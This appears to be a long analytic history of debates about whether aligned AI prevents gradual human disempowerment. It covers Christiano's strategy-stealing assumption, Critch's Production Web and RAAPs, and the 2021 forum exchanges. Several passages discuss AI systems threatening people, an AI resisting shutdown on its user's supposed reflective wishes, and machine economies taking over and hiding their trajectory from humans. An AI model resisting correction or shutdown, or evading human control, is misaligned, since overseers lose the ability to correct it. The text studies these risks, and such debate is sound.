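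Persuasion is a danger because anyone who can change what a user wants can redirect the user's aligned AI without tampering with the AI itself. An AI with a fixed goal can't be redirected this way. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with anyone who might manipulate them, but most would hate to live like that, and isolation could reduce their influence over society. Persuasion may also favour some values over others. If it is easier to persuade people to adopt simple values than complicated ones, people with complicated values can't use persuasion as successfully. People's need to stay alive is a related weakness. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they may have no equivalent threat if the AI is less fragile than they are.

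Reckless actors have an advantage whenever caution means giving something up. A small group that risks human extinction gets the whole benefit of its gamble but bears only part of the loss. It also benefits as much as anyone from the care that larger groups take. Christiano did not think this was a big deal, because it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Dai answered that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this might deserve its own entry.

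Threats break the condition that the shares always add up to the same total, since both sides can end up with nothing. A toy game later posted on LessWrong shows how much this can matter. Only one of two sides can win. Both value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but the cautious side values its rival's victory at 2, while the reckless side values it at 0. Each side in turn, starting with the cautious one, may press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If neither presses, they have equal chances of winning. The reckless side would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The cautious side can foresee this. It can press first, which is worth 1.8 to it, wait for its rival to press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, or surrender, which is worth 2. It surrenders because it cares more about avoiding ruin, even though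 both sides had the same button and neither pressed it.

People disagree about how closely the real contest resembles that game. If the competitors are mainly after the resources of distant stars, the total is nearly fixed and Taylor's condition roughly holds, unless they have to use up much of those resources to win them, as in Hanson's model.

Coordination is perhaps the failure closest to the later debate. Machines with one simple goal can agree on what to do and may be able to check that others will keep their promises. Ninety-nine human groups disagree about religion, borders and taxes, and have to rely on treaties and courts. Taylor's proof does not require the human groups to cooperate, so disunity alone does not invalidate it. But if many small unaligned systems can pool their resources and act as one, while human groups of the same size cannot, the human groups are worse at gaining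 influence. An honest AI adviser in each group might help by brokering agreements, but the 2025 example of the AI diplomats leaves open whether advisers would succeed.

### Spending nine tenths

The last item on the list applies even without threats or manipulation. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future, such as having good food and time with their children now.

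Suppose again that people hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 per cent. People invest a tenth of their resources in the future and spend the rest on living, while the AI invests everything. The human investment is 9.9 and the AI's is 1, so the AI's share of future influence rises from 1 per cent to 1/(9.9 + 1), or about 9 per cent, without the AI having to outwit anyone.

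Christiano called this a one-time advantage. He suggested looking only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, much as he had in his 2013 essay on patient investors. Once the money for lunches is set aside, that part starts with 9.9 to the AI's 1. From then on it can do whatever the AI does, so if both investments double, they become 19.8 and 2, and their shares stay the same.

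This depends on people leaving the investment alone. If they also spent nine tenths of the remainder in the next round, they would have 0.99 against the AI's 1, so the AI would already hold about half. The loss happens only once if long-term savings are kept in a separate fund that no later parliament or generation spends. The patient investors of the 2013 essay would keep such a fund, but that doesn't settle whether people in general would still have influence.

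Dai thought Christiano was too quick to accept even a one-time loss. After enough reflection, people might conclude that they should have cared far more about the long term, in which case a single loss could still eliminate much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who fail to understand or care about the long-run future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up. He was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he said this probably belonged on the list too.

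### Can an obedient AI keep up?

Dai's main objection was more basic. Christiano wanted to build "corrigible" AI, which roughly means AI that helps its users stay informed and in control and lets them correct it. Dai argued that human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects its user's present preferences will also respect those mistakes, and unaligned rivals will exploit them. One such mistake is failing to understand subtle strategies, which prevents users from stealing them.

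In the cement industry, for example, a rival's unconstrained AI might buy an obscure insurer as part of a plan that will pay off in eight years. The loyal chief executive finds the same plan and takes it to the board, but the directors don't fully understand the explanation and dislike the parts they do understand. The company falls behind if they reject the plan, but if they approve it, it is unclear whether the board is still in charge.

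Christiano answered that by a user's short-term preference he meant something broader than an instruction to start a car company. He meant something more like a wish to make money and stay in control of the company and its profits, or simply to gain flexible influence. An AI that served this wish would have every reason to find strategies as good as its rivals'.

Dai found this hard to square with Christiano's earlier posts, where the examples had been much humbler. In one of them, an AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and makes no attempt to pursue very different goals on the user's behalf. Dai suspected that Christiano was using the narrow sense to argue that the AI was safe and the broad sense to argue that it could compete. Christiano replied that those humbler designs were steps in the training of stronger systems, and that nobody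 was meant to deploy them against unaligned AI. (He later admitted that he had used the word "narrow" inconsistently.)

Christiano then said that the AI should satisfy the user's "preferences-on-reflection", meaning roughly what the user would prefer after thinking it through under good conditions. He argued that nothing less would make sense, because in a sufficiently complicated world a user cannot tell whether they are in control. A preference for being in control therefore has to refer to what they would recognise as control if they understood the situation. The directors may dislike buying the insurer, but on reflection they want the company to survive under their direction, and the purchase serves that.

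Issa Rice, who joined the discussion, counted six ways in which a preference could be "short" or "long" and asked which of them Christiano meant. Rice and Dai both worried that an AI could please the reflective user while making the actual user unhappy. Dai gave the example of an AI that resists being switched off because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano thought that a well-calibrated AI that decided not to defer to its user should be right on average, but that developers might want to guarantee that people could always correct it, as a safeguard. Dai then observed that the AI would also have to learn how people reflect and whose reflection to follow, and that nobody had shown this to be easy. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that things were most likely to fail because it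 wasn't.

Christiano's reply probably does preserve the AI's ability to compete, but the more the AI acts on what its user would say after reflection, rather than what the user actually says, the more the outcome depends on the AI's judgement. Protecting the user's ability to switch the AI off reduces that dependence, but it also partly restores the competitive handicap, since users can switch off good strategies as well as bad ones. An aligned AI might therefore protect its user's wealth and position very well while the user understands less and less of what it does. Whether the user has then kept their influence depends on what control means, which neither Dai nor Christiano settled in 2019.

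### A good enough approximation

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and concluded that it was not really true but was a good enough approximation. One later reader accepted nearly all of his details but concluded that the assumption was more or less totally false and not worth people's time. Others have complained that people cite the assumption as if it were a theorem.

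Much of this disagreement comes from people using the assumption for different purposes. It is a good enough approximation for judging whether a small amount of unaligned AI would inevitably take over the whole future, since an estimate of 91 per cent for humanity instead of 99 is close enough. It is a much poorer guide to whether people could lose control of companies and governments when all AI is aligned. That scenario lacks the 1 per cent of hostile AI, so only the exceptions to the assumption remain, and drifting institutions and poor coordination are among the main ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless relied on the assumption in 2025 when he argued that aligned AI would do much to prevent gradual disempowerment.

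## 2020 and 2021: Critch's case that aligning each system is not enough

Christiano had asked whether people with aligned AI could hold their own against a small amount of unaligned AI. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, was more worried about what happens when many AI systems with different owners meet. On a September 2020 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he said the most likely way for AI to destroy humanity was through the side effects of competition among many AI systems and the parties behind them, effects that companies have little commercial reason to prevent.

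### One or many on each side

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Critch had published with David Krueger that June, treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the responsibility to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because it extends more easily to groups. If a thousand people use a thousand systems, "aligned" could mean that each system serves its own user, or that all the systems together serve all the users.

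Counting one or many on each side gives four cases:

- **One human, one AI.** Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, who delegates to an employee, Bob, and can revoke his building pass if he starts behaving erratically.
- **One human, many AI systems.** A company runs a fleet of AI systems. Switching off one of them may be safe when switching off all of them is not, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not every doctor on the same day.
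- **Many humans, one AI.** A committee oversees a powerful system. A member who suspects that it is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the proposal might fail and the system might hear of it and make itself harder to shut down.
- **Many humans, many AI systems.** Two self-driving cars meet, each carrying a passenger. Each car must protect its own passenger well enough to keep a customer, but it also has to respect the other car. With enough cars on the road, they must also avoid causing traffic jams together.

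Another of their examples is closer to gradual disempowerment. Alice now runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she hires one to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she hands over the headlines. She gets what she asks for at each step, but eventually the firm writes every post. Critch and Krueger give three reasons why AI might push people out of a role like this: people may be slower, they may make worse decisions, and business partners may trust a program more because, unlike a human mind, it can be opened to inspection.

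Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with one human and one AI. Critch and Krueger found this understandable, because that case is simpler to think about, it is still hard to make a machine do what even one person wants, and any extinction caused by AI can be described as a machine failing to do what people wanted. But they didn't expect the simple case to last. Outsiders would demand a share in the control of any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also sell copies, and rival laboratories would build their own systems. Success with one human and one AI could therefore do harm by quickly filling the world with systems whose designers had never studied how they would interact.

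Critch and Krueger mention one precedent that suggests people might cope without special research and one that suggests they might not. The first is the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The second is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that resulted from competing investors' trading algorithms. Critch and Krueger do not decide which precedent is the better guide, but argue that preparing is wise either way. People had much more time to react to the ozone damage than to the crash, so much depends on how fast AI systems would interact.

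### Where an extra researcher would do most good

In November 2020 Critch turned this into career advice. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave each of ten fields scores out of ten for how much new work in it would reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, and for how neglected it was. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

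| Field | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to make group decisions from individuals' preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
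| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems causing damage while they do a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
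| Preference learning | Work out what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep systems working when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Companies will fund research in the lowest-ranked fields anyway. A company can't sell a product that breaks in new surroundings, and advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. Critch thought that an extra researcher in these fields would mostly help companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them. He thought the same of alignment research in general, and said he felt some trepidation about posting this view on the Alignment Forum.

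Critch rated some research on individuals above some research on groups. Interpretability concerns one person and one system, yet it shares the top mark, partly because rival companies and countries may cooperate more easily if they can inspect each other's AI. Research on training many systems together gets only 2. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of machines, and he worried that machines that learned to cooperate with one another might leave people out.

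Critch also had a theory of how technical papers could influence politics. People will demand things of AI companies, such as that their systems be fair or not endanger humanity. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the necessary technique is ten years away, but much less easily once computer scientists have shown roughly how to meet it. Critch expected the need for such techniques to be greatest after researchers had solved alignment for individual users. Companies would then sell aligned AI widely, and the economy would become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so they would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thought it would be a terrible idea to leave the design of those algorithms to future AI, because people would then be less able to check whether its answers were reasonable.

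Some readers doubted the political theory. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, pointed out that such companies already have to document their development process and submit to audits, and that governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without any new computer science. Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, and that established companies often capture their regulators.

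Christiano questioned the more basic claim about release dates. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so that research only makes the date earlier. Christiano argued that if companies instead release it once reliability and speed together are good enough, research on reliability would also make the released products more reliable, if somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so heavily that one can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. The argument from neglect can hold without Critch's assumption, since a crowded field may need extra people less, but the claim that alignment research is unhelpful depends heavily on it.

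Christiano also thought that aligned AI would give people obvious ways to handle their collective problems. Individuals, firms and governments could all use it, and AI systems that represented people could take part in markets and democracies. If people were losing track of how society worked, AI could help them understand and influence it, and Christiano thought that building such AI was a problem of aligning one system with one person. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's agency might only hasten a bad outcome. He wanted AI that also fitted safely into society, which meant that it had to be fair and transparent to outsiders. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what each system was doing. An AI might work out that becoming more transparent would benefit its user, but Critch preferred to build it that way from the start.

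### Bob's business and everyone's future

The day before Critch's post, Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) described a case that seems to involve both bad motives in machines and bad choices by people. Bob owns a struggling business and can buy an AI strategy system that would make the business thrive and change his life. He suspects that if everyone buys such a system, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace expects him to buy it anyway, much as companies keep using petrol vehicles even if their owners believe climate change will eventually be catastrophic.

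The systems gather resources and influence over the centuries. Their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, so they end up devoting the universe's resources to many thriving twenty-first-century companies. Bob gets what he wanted, but everyone who might have had a better future loses that chance.

Critch later cited this as a case of short-sighted use of *aligned* AI, meaning AI that does what its users want. Grace wrote that the outcome required both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI, and by Christiano's definition she seems to be right. The system does things that please Bob, but it is trying to do something else, and the difference becomes important only after his death. An intent-aligned system might still have helped Bob at other people's expense, but it would have had no reason of its own to fill the universe with nominally successful companies. Even without misalignment,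 Bob would still be willing to trade away a future that he neither owns nor cares about. But if an aligned system were just as profitable, even a selfish Bob would have no reason to prefer the misaligned one, so the size of the alignment tax matters a great deal.

### The Production Web

ARCHES already outlined a larger story in which companies that run themselves replace human institutions, expand into mining, oil and forestry, and eventually keep an economy growing without people. Humanity then has nothing to trade that the companies need. Critch and Krueger call AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. The machine economy could be prepotent as a whole, even though no single person or organisation was responsible for creating it.

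Critch filled in the details in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The first version of his Production Web resembles Alexander's ascended economy, and goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to make management software, which studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions.
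2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that hold back fall behind.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join factories that can build almost anything, and together they can operate without input from any company outside the group.
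4. One of these firms develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of the firms. The workers get very generous retirement packages.
5. Banks run by humans are too slow, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Critics can't easily prove harm in court either, because competition law looks at the welfare of consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.
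7. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with their long-term survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot get past their defences. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

Each company roughly maximises production in its sector, but its true objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that training tuned for productive business. The exchange that followed was about whether an intent-aligned system would behave like this.

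Critch then retold the story with some parts changed. In one version, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

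The fastest version takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for creating "decentralised autonomous organisations", programs that negotiate deals and earn digital money for themselves. Five exist after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000, and give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. In the second year three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and humans again die out.

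### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch attributes the common ending to a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, that all the versions contain. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave it.

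In the Production Web, competition pushes companies that fall behind on automation to catch up. Critch describes this as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does for room temperature. A cement company that keeps its human managers closes deals more slowly and loses customers to automated rivals. Whether it then automates or shrinks, a larger share of the industry runs without people. Banks face the same pressure, because those that don't automate lose clients to those that have. It therefore makes little difference whether managers or engineers are replaced first.

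The process need not involve trade. Critch also imagines two countries that watch each other's weapons with AI and threaten to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another they alert people who have orders to retaliate. A malfunction kills everyone in both. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the policy of mutual threats is part of the cause whoever presses the button. (Critch does not think all such processes are bad. He hopes, for example, that companies might compete to supply better ways of regulating AI.)

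The retellings are weaker evidence than they may seem. They vary who automates first, how banks respond and how quickly everything happens, but competition is always strong, governments can never act together, and the companies' objectives never include human survival. Testing whether the ending is robust would require varying those conditions too. The stories do make clear what a RAAP would be, and why slowing down one company or replacing one AI system might achieve very little.

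Critch thinks the disaster can be described in two compatible ways, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. In the agent-focused description, many agents each contributed to the disaster, so the natural remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against human marginalisation and extinction. This requires more than intent alignment, because an AI chief executive with such a preference might have to refuse an order from its board. Nearly every agent would also need the preference, because a company whose AI refuses profitable deals will lose business to companies whose AI accepts them.

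In the agent-agnostic description, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence. The corresponding remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. In the cement industry, this might mean a rule that a person must read every contract, with inspections so that no company could gain by breaking the rule. Critch considered both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary. He conceded that nobody had yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what evidence would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

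## The 2021 exchange over whether aligned AI prevents the Production Web

Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. The comments became a long argument about whether the Production Web could happen if every company's AI were loyal to the company's owners. Christiano, Carl Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, thought it very probably could not. They read Critch's stories as ordinary misalignment in many companies at once, because the machines in them badly fail the people they work for. Critch thought humanity could die out even if each machine served its owner fairly well.

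### Why doesn't the chief executive warn the board?

Kosoy did not see why the stories called for a new kind of alignment research, since the management software was clearly not pursuing its users' goals. She could think of three reasons why a world with many AI systems might need extra technical work, but she found none of them in the stories. Systems serving different users might get stuck in an outcome that all the users would prefer to leave. Aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so making them safe could not reduce their performance much. She suspected that this was not strictly possible and that aligned AI would need a large head start. A single system with several users would also have to balance their goals.

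Critch replied that he was asking only for more work in existing fields, such as fairness, transparency and training many systems together, not for a new kind of research. He also wondered whether Kosoy was inferring misalignment just from the bad ending, and asked her to name a decision that a loyal system would not have made.

Christiano thought the stories contained too few concrete decisions to judge one by one, so he asked about the gaps. If every machine in a company aims to benefit the shareholders, he asked, when does that goal disappear? He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why companies produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't explain what anyone does with the proceeds. In the stories, companies still build and power factories when water and oxygen run short, so he thought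 machines that served people should put as much effort into securing water. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading.

Another commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now, because they aim to raise the share price instead. A company might raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor in which the same person owns shares. An AI chief executive told to maximise the share price would do these things too. Christiano's standard was more demanding, because he asked whether real resources reached the shareholders.

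Critch answered the question about the board with a story. At first, the AI chief executive holds regular "alignment check-ins", at which the directors correct its picture of what they want. The directors come to feel that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the AI to act without them. It may well warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every other board does the same while wishing the rest would stop. Neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to negotiate a halt, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

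In Critch's version, the chief executive warns the board, and the board overrules it. This answers Christiano's question but raises another. One commenter expected several AI chief executives to see the danger independently, take a plan to their boards and then approach one another. The commenter asked why these systems, if they were loyal and clever, wouldn't invent the bargaining methods that Critch wanted human researchers to develop now.

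Kosoy had much the same doubt. She took Critch to be arguing that alignment always reduces performance somewhat, that competition pushes companies to give up alignment, and that systems designed to cooperate could make deals to keep it. She thought this argument had merit, but replied that if each system was already loyal to its owner, the owners could have their first, uncooperative systems design cooperative ones. An uncooperative system would also have a reason to make itself cooperative, as long as it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Kosoy found it plausible that solving alignment for one system and one user would also produce cooperation, though she wanted more research on the question.

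This depends a good deal on timing. The cement companies' AI systems have to become good at negotiating before their boards give up the check-ins, because afterwards the boards may no longer be able to judge a deal. The law might also have to change, because a cartel arranged by AI systems would still be illegal.

### Aligned, or aligned to a degree

Critch thought part of the disagreement was over the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to use it as a yes-or-no property, while Critch used it to mean a degree of alignment, or the process of increasing it. Critch considered the yes-or-no usage unsafe because it encourages people to round numbers very close to 1 up to 1. That rounding matters when many such numbers are multiplied together, since 0.9999^(10^6) is about 4 × 10^-44 rather than 1.

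The calculation applies only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them. If a cement company makes a million decisions and each loses 0.01 per cent of what remains of the board's wishes, almost nothing of those wishes survives, but if each decision separately falls 0.01 per cent short of what the board wanted, the board still gets 99.99 per cent. Critch considered whether a nearly aligned system would correct itself and become fully aligned. He doubted that this would work from many starting points, and thought its success would depend on what other parties were bargaining for.

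Christiano accepted that alignment was a matter of degree, and thought it was too messy to capture in a single number. But he argued that the systems in the stories would score very badly, because they know they could do much better for their principals and don't care. He considered a chief executive that kept the board "locally happy" while drifting further from what the board really wanted to be a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent, rather than a slight imperfection. He said one would expect this behavior from deploying existing machine learning systems with no progress on alignment. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask, unless you check on them every day.

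Christiano's definition of alignment covers a system's motives and not its knowledge, so an aligned chief executive can still make mistakes. Without check-ins, it might misjudge how the directors would weigh profits against the jobs at an old plant. But a capable system would almost certainly notice that it was using up the directors' drinking water. Christiano's charge is therefore very convincing about the end of Critch's stories, where everyone dies. It is less convincing about the middle, where the boards are rich and understand less every year, because a loyal system might honestly believe that the boards had chosen this.

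Another reader suspected that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team could do a check-in in a couple of days, a system that missed a few would be only slightly misaligned, but a system would be far from aligned to begin with if it needed a check-in that took a good part of the human effort that went into training it. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but be too slow for the market.

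Another commenter offered Critch a numerical example in which two powerful systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Training has taught them to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable, two systems that are each "pretty much aligned" produce a disaster together. The commenter doubted this example because a system that plans by predicting what people would approve of would not choose a contest whose result they would hate. Systems that bargain so badly might also cripple each other long before they could take over the world's resources.

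### How much it costs to keep people

Critch's underlying worry was that organisations that seek only to acquire more resources tend to beat organisations that want something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that this could happen but thought it would be extremely slow. He cited Shulman's 2012 argument that patient colonists lose almost nothing in a race through space. He also wrote that if the average savings rate is 99 per cent and yours is 95 per cent, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

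Christiano did not show how he got this figure. Suppose that everyone's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate. When the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, yours has grown by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. Your share of the total is then

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of what it was, so you have lost about a third. A different assumption gives a result closer to his. If you keep 95 per cent of everything you own each time the economy doubles, while others keep 99 per cent, your share falls to about 58 per cent of its original size. Either way, you have a smaller share of the economy but are thousands of times richer.

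The example works partly because 95 is close to 99. Christiano put the world's actual savings rate at about 25 per cent. If machines that saved everything made up nearly the whole economy, and people went on saving a quarter, the first formula would give 10,000^(0.25 − 1), so people would keep a thousandth of their original share. Christiano thought people could avoid this, because a society could use a small fraction of what it owned at the start to give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life, and invest the rest.

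Like the strategy-stealing argument, this takes people's starting shares as given, so it doesn't help someone who owns nothing. The example also leaves out differences in returns, so it can't show what happens if the machines invest better than people do, and it assumes that nobody taxes or takes the savings. Christiano said that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers, which would help people. Countries with low taxes might gradually outgrow the others, he said, but war has usually redistributed wealth much faster. He thought competition could most obviously do harm through insecure property and wars between blocs with different savings rates. In that case, he argued, people should be discussing which treaties would prevent those wars, and it made little difference whether managers or engineers lost their jobs first.

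Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when companies that ignored human values might pull ahead quickly because the people who built them had failed to agree on anything better.

The two also differed over whom the economy serves today. Christiano asked whether Critch thought that people trading with one another had already lost sight of their basic goals. Critch said he was not yet sure that they mostly had, but he thought society was on a slippery slope, since many people feel that their employers use them for purposes they don't share. Christiano called this an important and common complaint, but took it to mean that the economy serves owners, managers and skilled workers better than others, not that companies fail their shareholders. This is a fair reply to the stories as Critch wrote them, but it also shows that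 Christiano's defence covers only the people the AI is aligned with, who in the Production Web are the shareholders.

### Advisers to a few powerful governments

Shulman thought that Critch had left out governments with loyal AI advisers. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year, and China produced over $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe would tell these powers' leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.

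Within a country, such advisers would help the government notice and suppress any AI company or product that tried to overthrow it. Between countries, a handful of powers could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman expected them to be about as motivated to do this as they are to avoid nuclear war, and much more than they are to deal with climate change. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

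The comparison with nuclear war depends on leaders believing they are about to die. A warning that human influence will shrink slightly each year for fifty years sounds more like a warning about climate change. So Shulman's argument, like Christiano's, is stronger against the extinction at the end of the Production Web scenario than against a slow loss of control that leaves people comfortable.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was, as a percentage, that American and Chinese culture would not race to the bottom on control over AI, and gave two figures of his own:

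| Event | Critch's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Two or more cultures progressively give up control over their technology until humans involuntarily die out | At least 10 per cent this century |
| A single power or system takes over the world | About 3 per cent at most |

He said the figures were the prices at which he would buy a bet on the first event and sell a bet on the second. Both were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressuring the technology industry.

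The figures show that Critch worried much more about competition than about a single takeover, but not what he thought would happen if alignment were solved, since machines that disobey their owners could also contribute to a race. Shulman made roughly this point in his reply. He thought it quite possible that a robot rebellion would involve software from several companies or countries. One party might gain an advantage by releasing a system without accepting the alignment tax, or a flaw in one leading company's software might spread to everyone who used it. Shulman thought competition was dangerous mainly because it would lead people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. He thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't. He gave no percentage, but overall he expected reasonably effective alignment of individual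 systems to eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

Another commenter then offered a variant of Critch's example of two countries that threaten each other with annihilation, in which war could start without reckless leaders or disloyal AI. Each government hands most of its military decisions to AI systems that it wrongly believes are excellent at making them. The systems are loyal but bad at bargaining, so they commit their countries to instant retaliation. They tell their governments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene.

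Shulman found it least plausible that governments would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be able to forecast the danger. Bargaining could still fail, but the failure shouldn't surprise governments on average, because each government's AI would have given it a realistic probability of failure beforehand.

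The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see that their systems were better than people at many things and wrongly assume that war was one of them. Competition could rush them into using the systems before anyone had properly tested their competence at war, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders could tell how competent their systems were, it might be only because researchers had already worked on cooperation between AI systems and built the tests. Even leaders who were free to take back control might be afraid to do so during a war.

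The war example is probably the thread's most convincing case of a disaster with aligned AI. Christiano's definition of alignment explicitly allows for a loyal system that makes terrible mistakes, so nobody could dismiss the example by calling the machines misaligned. Shulman instead had to predict that AI would be too competent for this to happen. But the war is sudden, and most of Critch's stories are about a slow loss of control in business.

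### Why would the production maximisers win?

Christiano kept asking what advantage Critch thought the ruthless side would have. Critch answered with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle to get the leaders of A and B to regulate it together. The subculture comes to dominate public discussion in A and makes A more productive, for example by fully automating its companies. By the time A's advantage threatens B, the leaders of A have little power to rein in the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. Power passes to people who don't particularly care whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control too, through carelessness or by choice.

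Critch stressed that the subculture's technology is aligned with the subculture. It helps the members get what they want, but they want the wrong things. The danger in this version therefore comes from conflict between people, which intent alignment was not meant to resolve.

But Christiano did not see why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. If the subculture was ahead because it was willing to use misaligned AI, or because its simple values were easier to build into machines, then the problem was still alignment. If it was ahead because it spent less on the present, the savings example suggested that the advantage was tiny. He could think of one other explanation, taken from Wei Dai: groups with shared values coordinate more easily. Dai had made a similar point about AI-run companies in *AGI will drastically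 increase economies of scale* (2019). If the people who produce research and the people who need it want different things, the producers may withhold their results while they haggle over the price, whereas a community with a single set of values would just share them.

Critch said that something like this was a theme of the Production Web. The easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it. More and more organisations would then exist that wanted only power or production, and they would cooperate easily because they shared the same simple goal. They would also have a reason to hide from B where this was leading. Meanwhile, A and B would still be arguing over whose culture should prevail.

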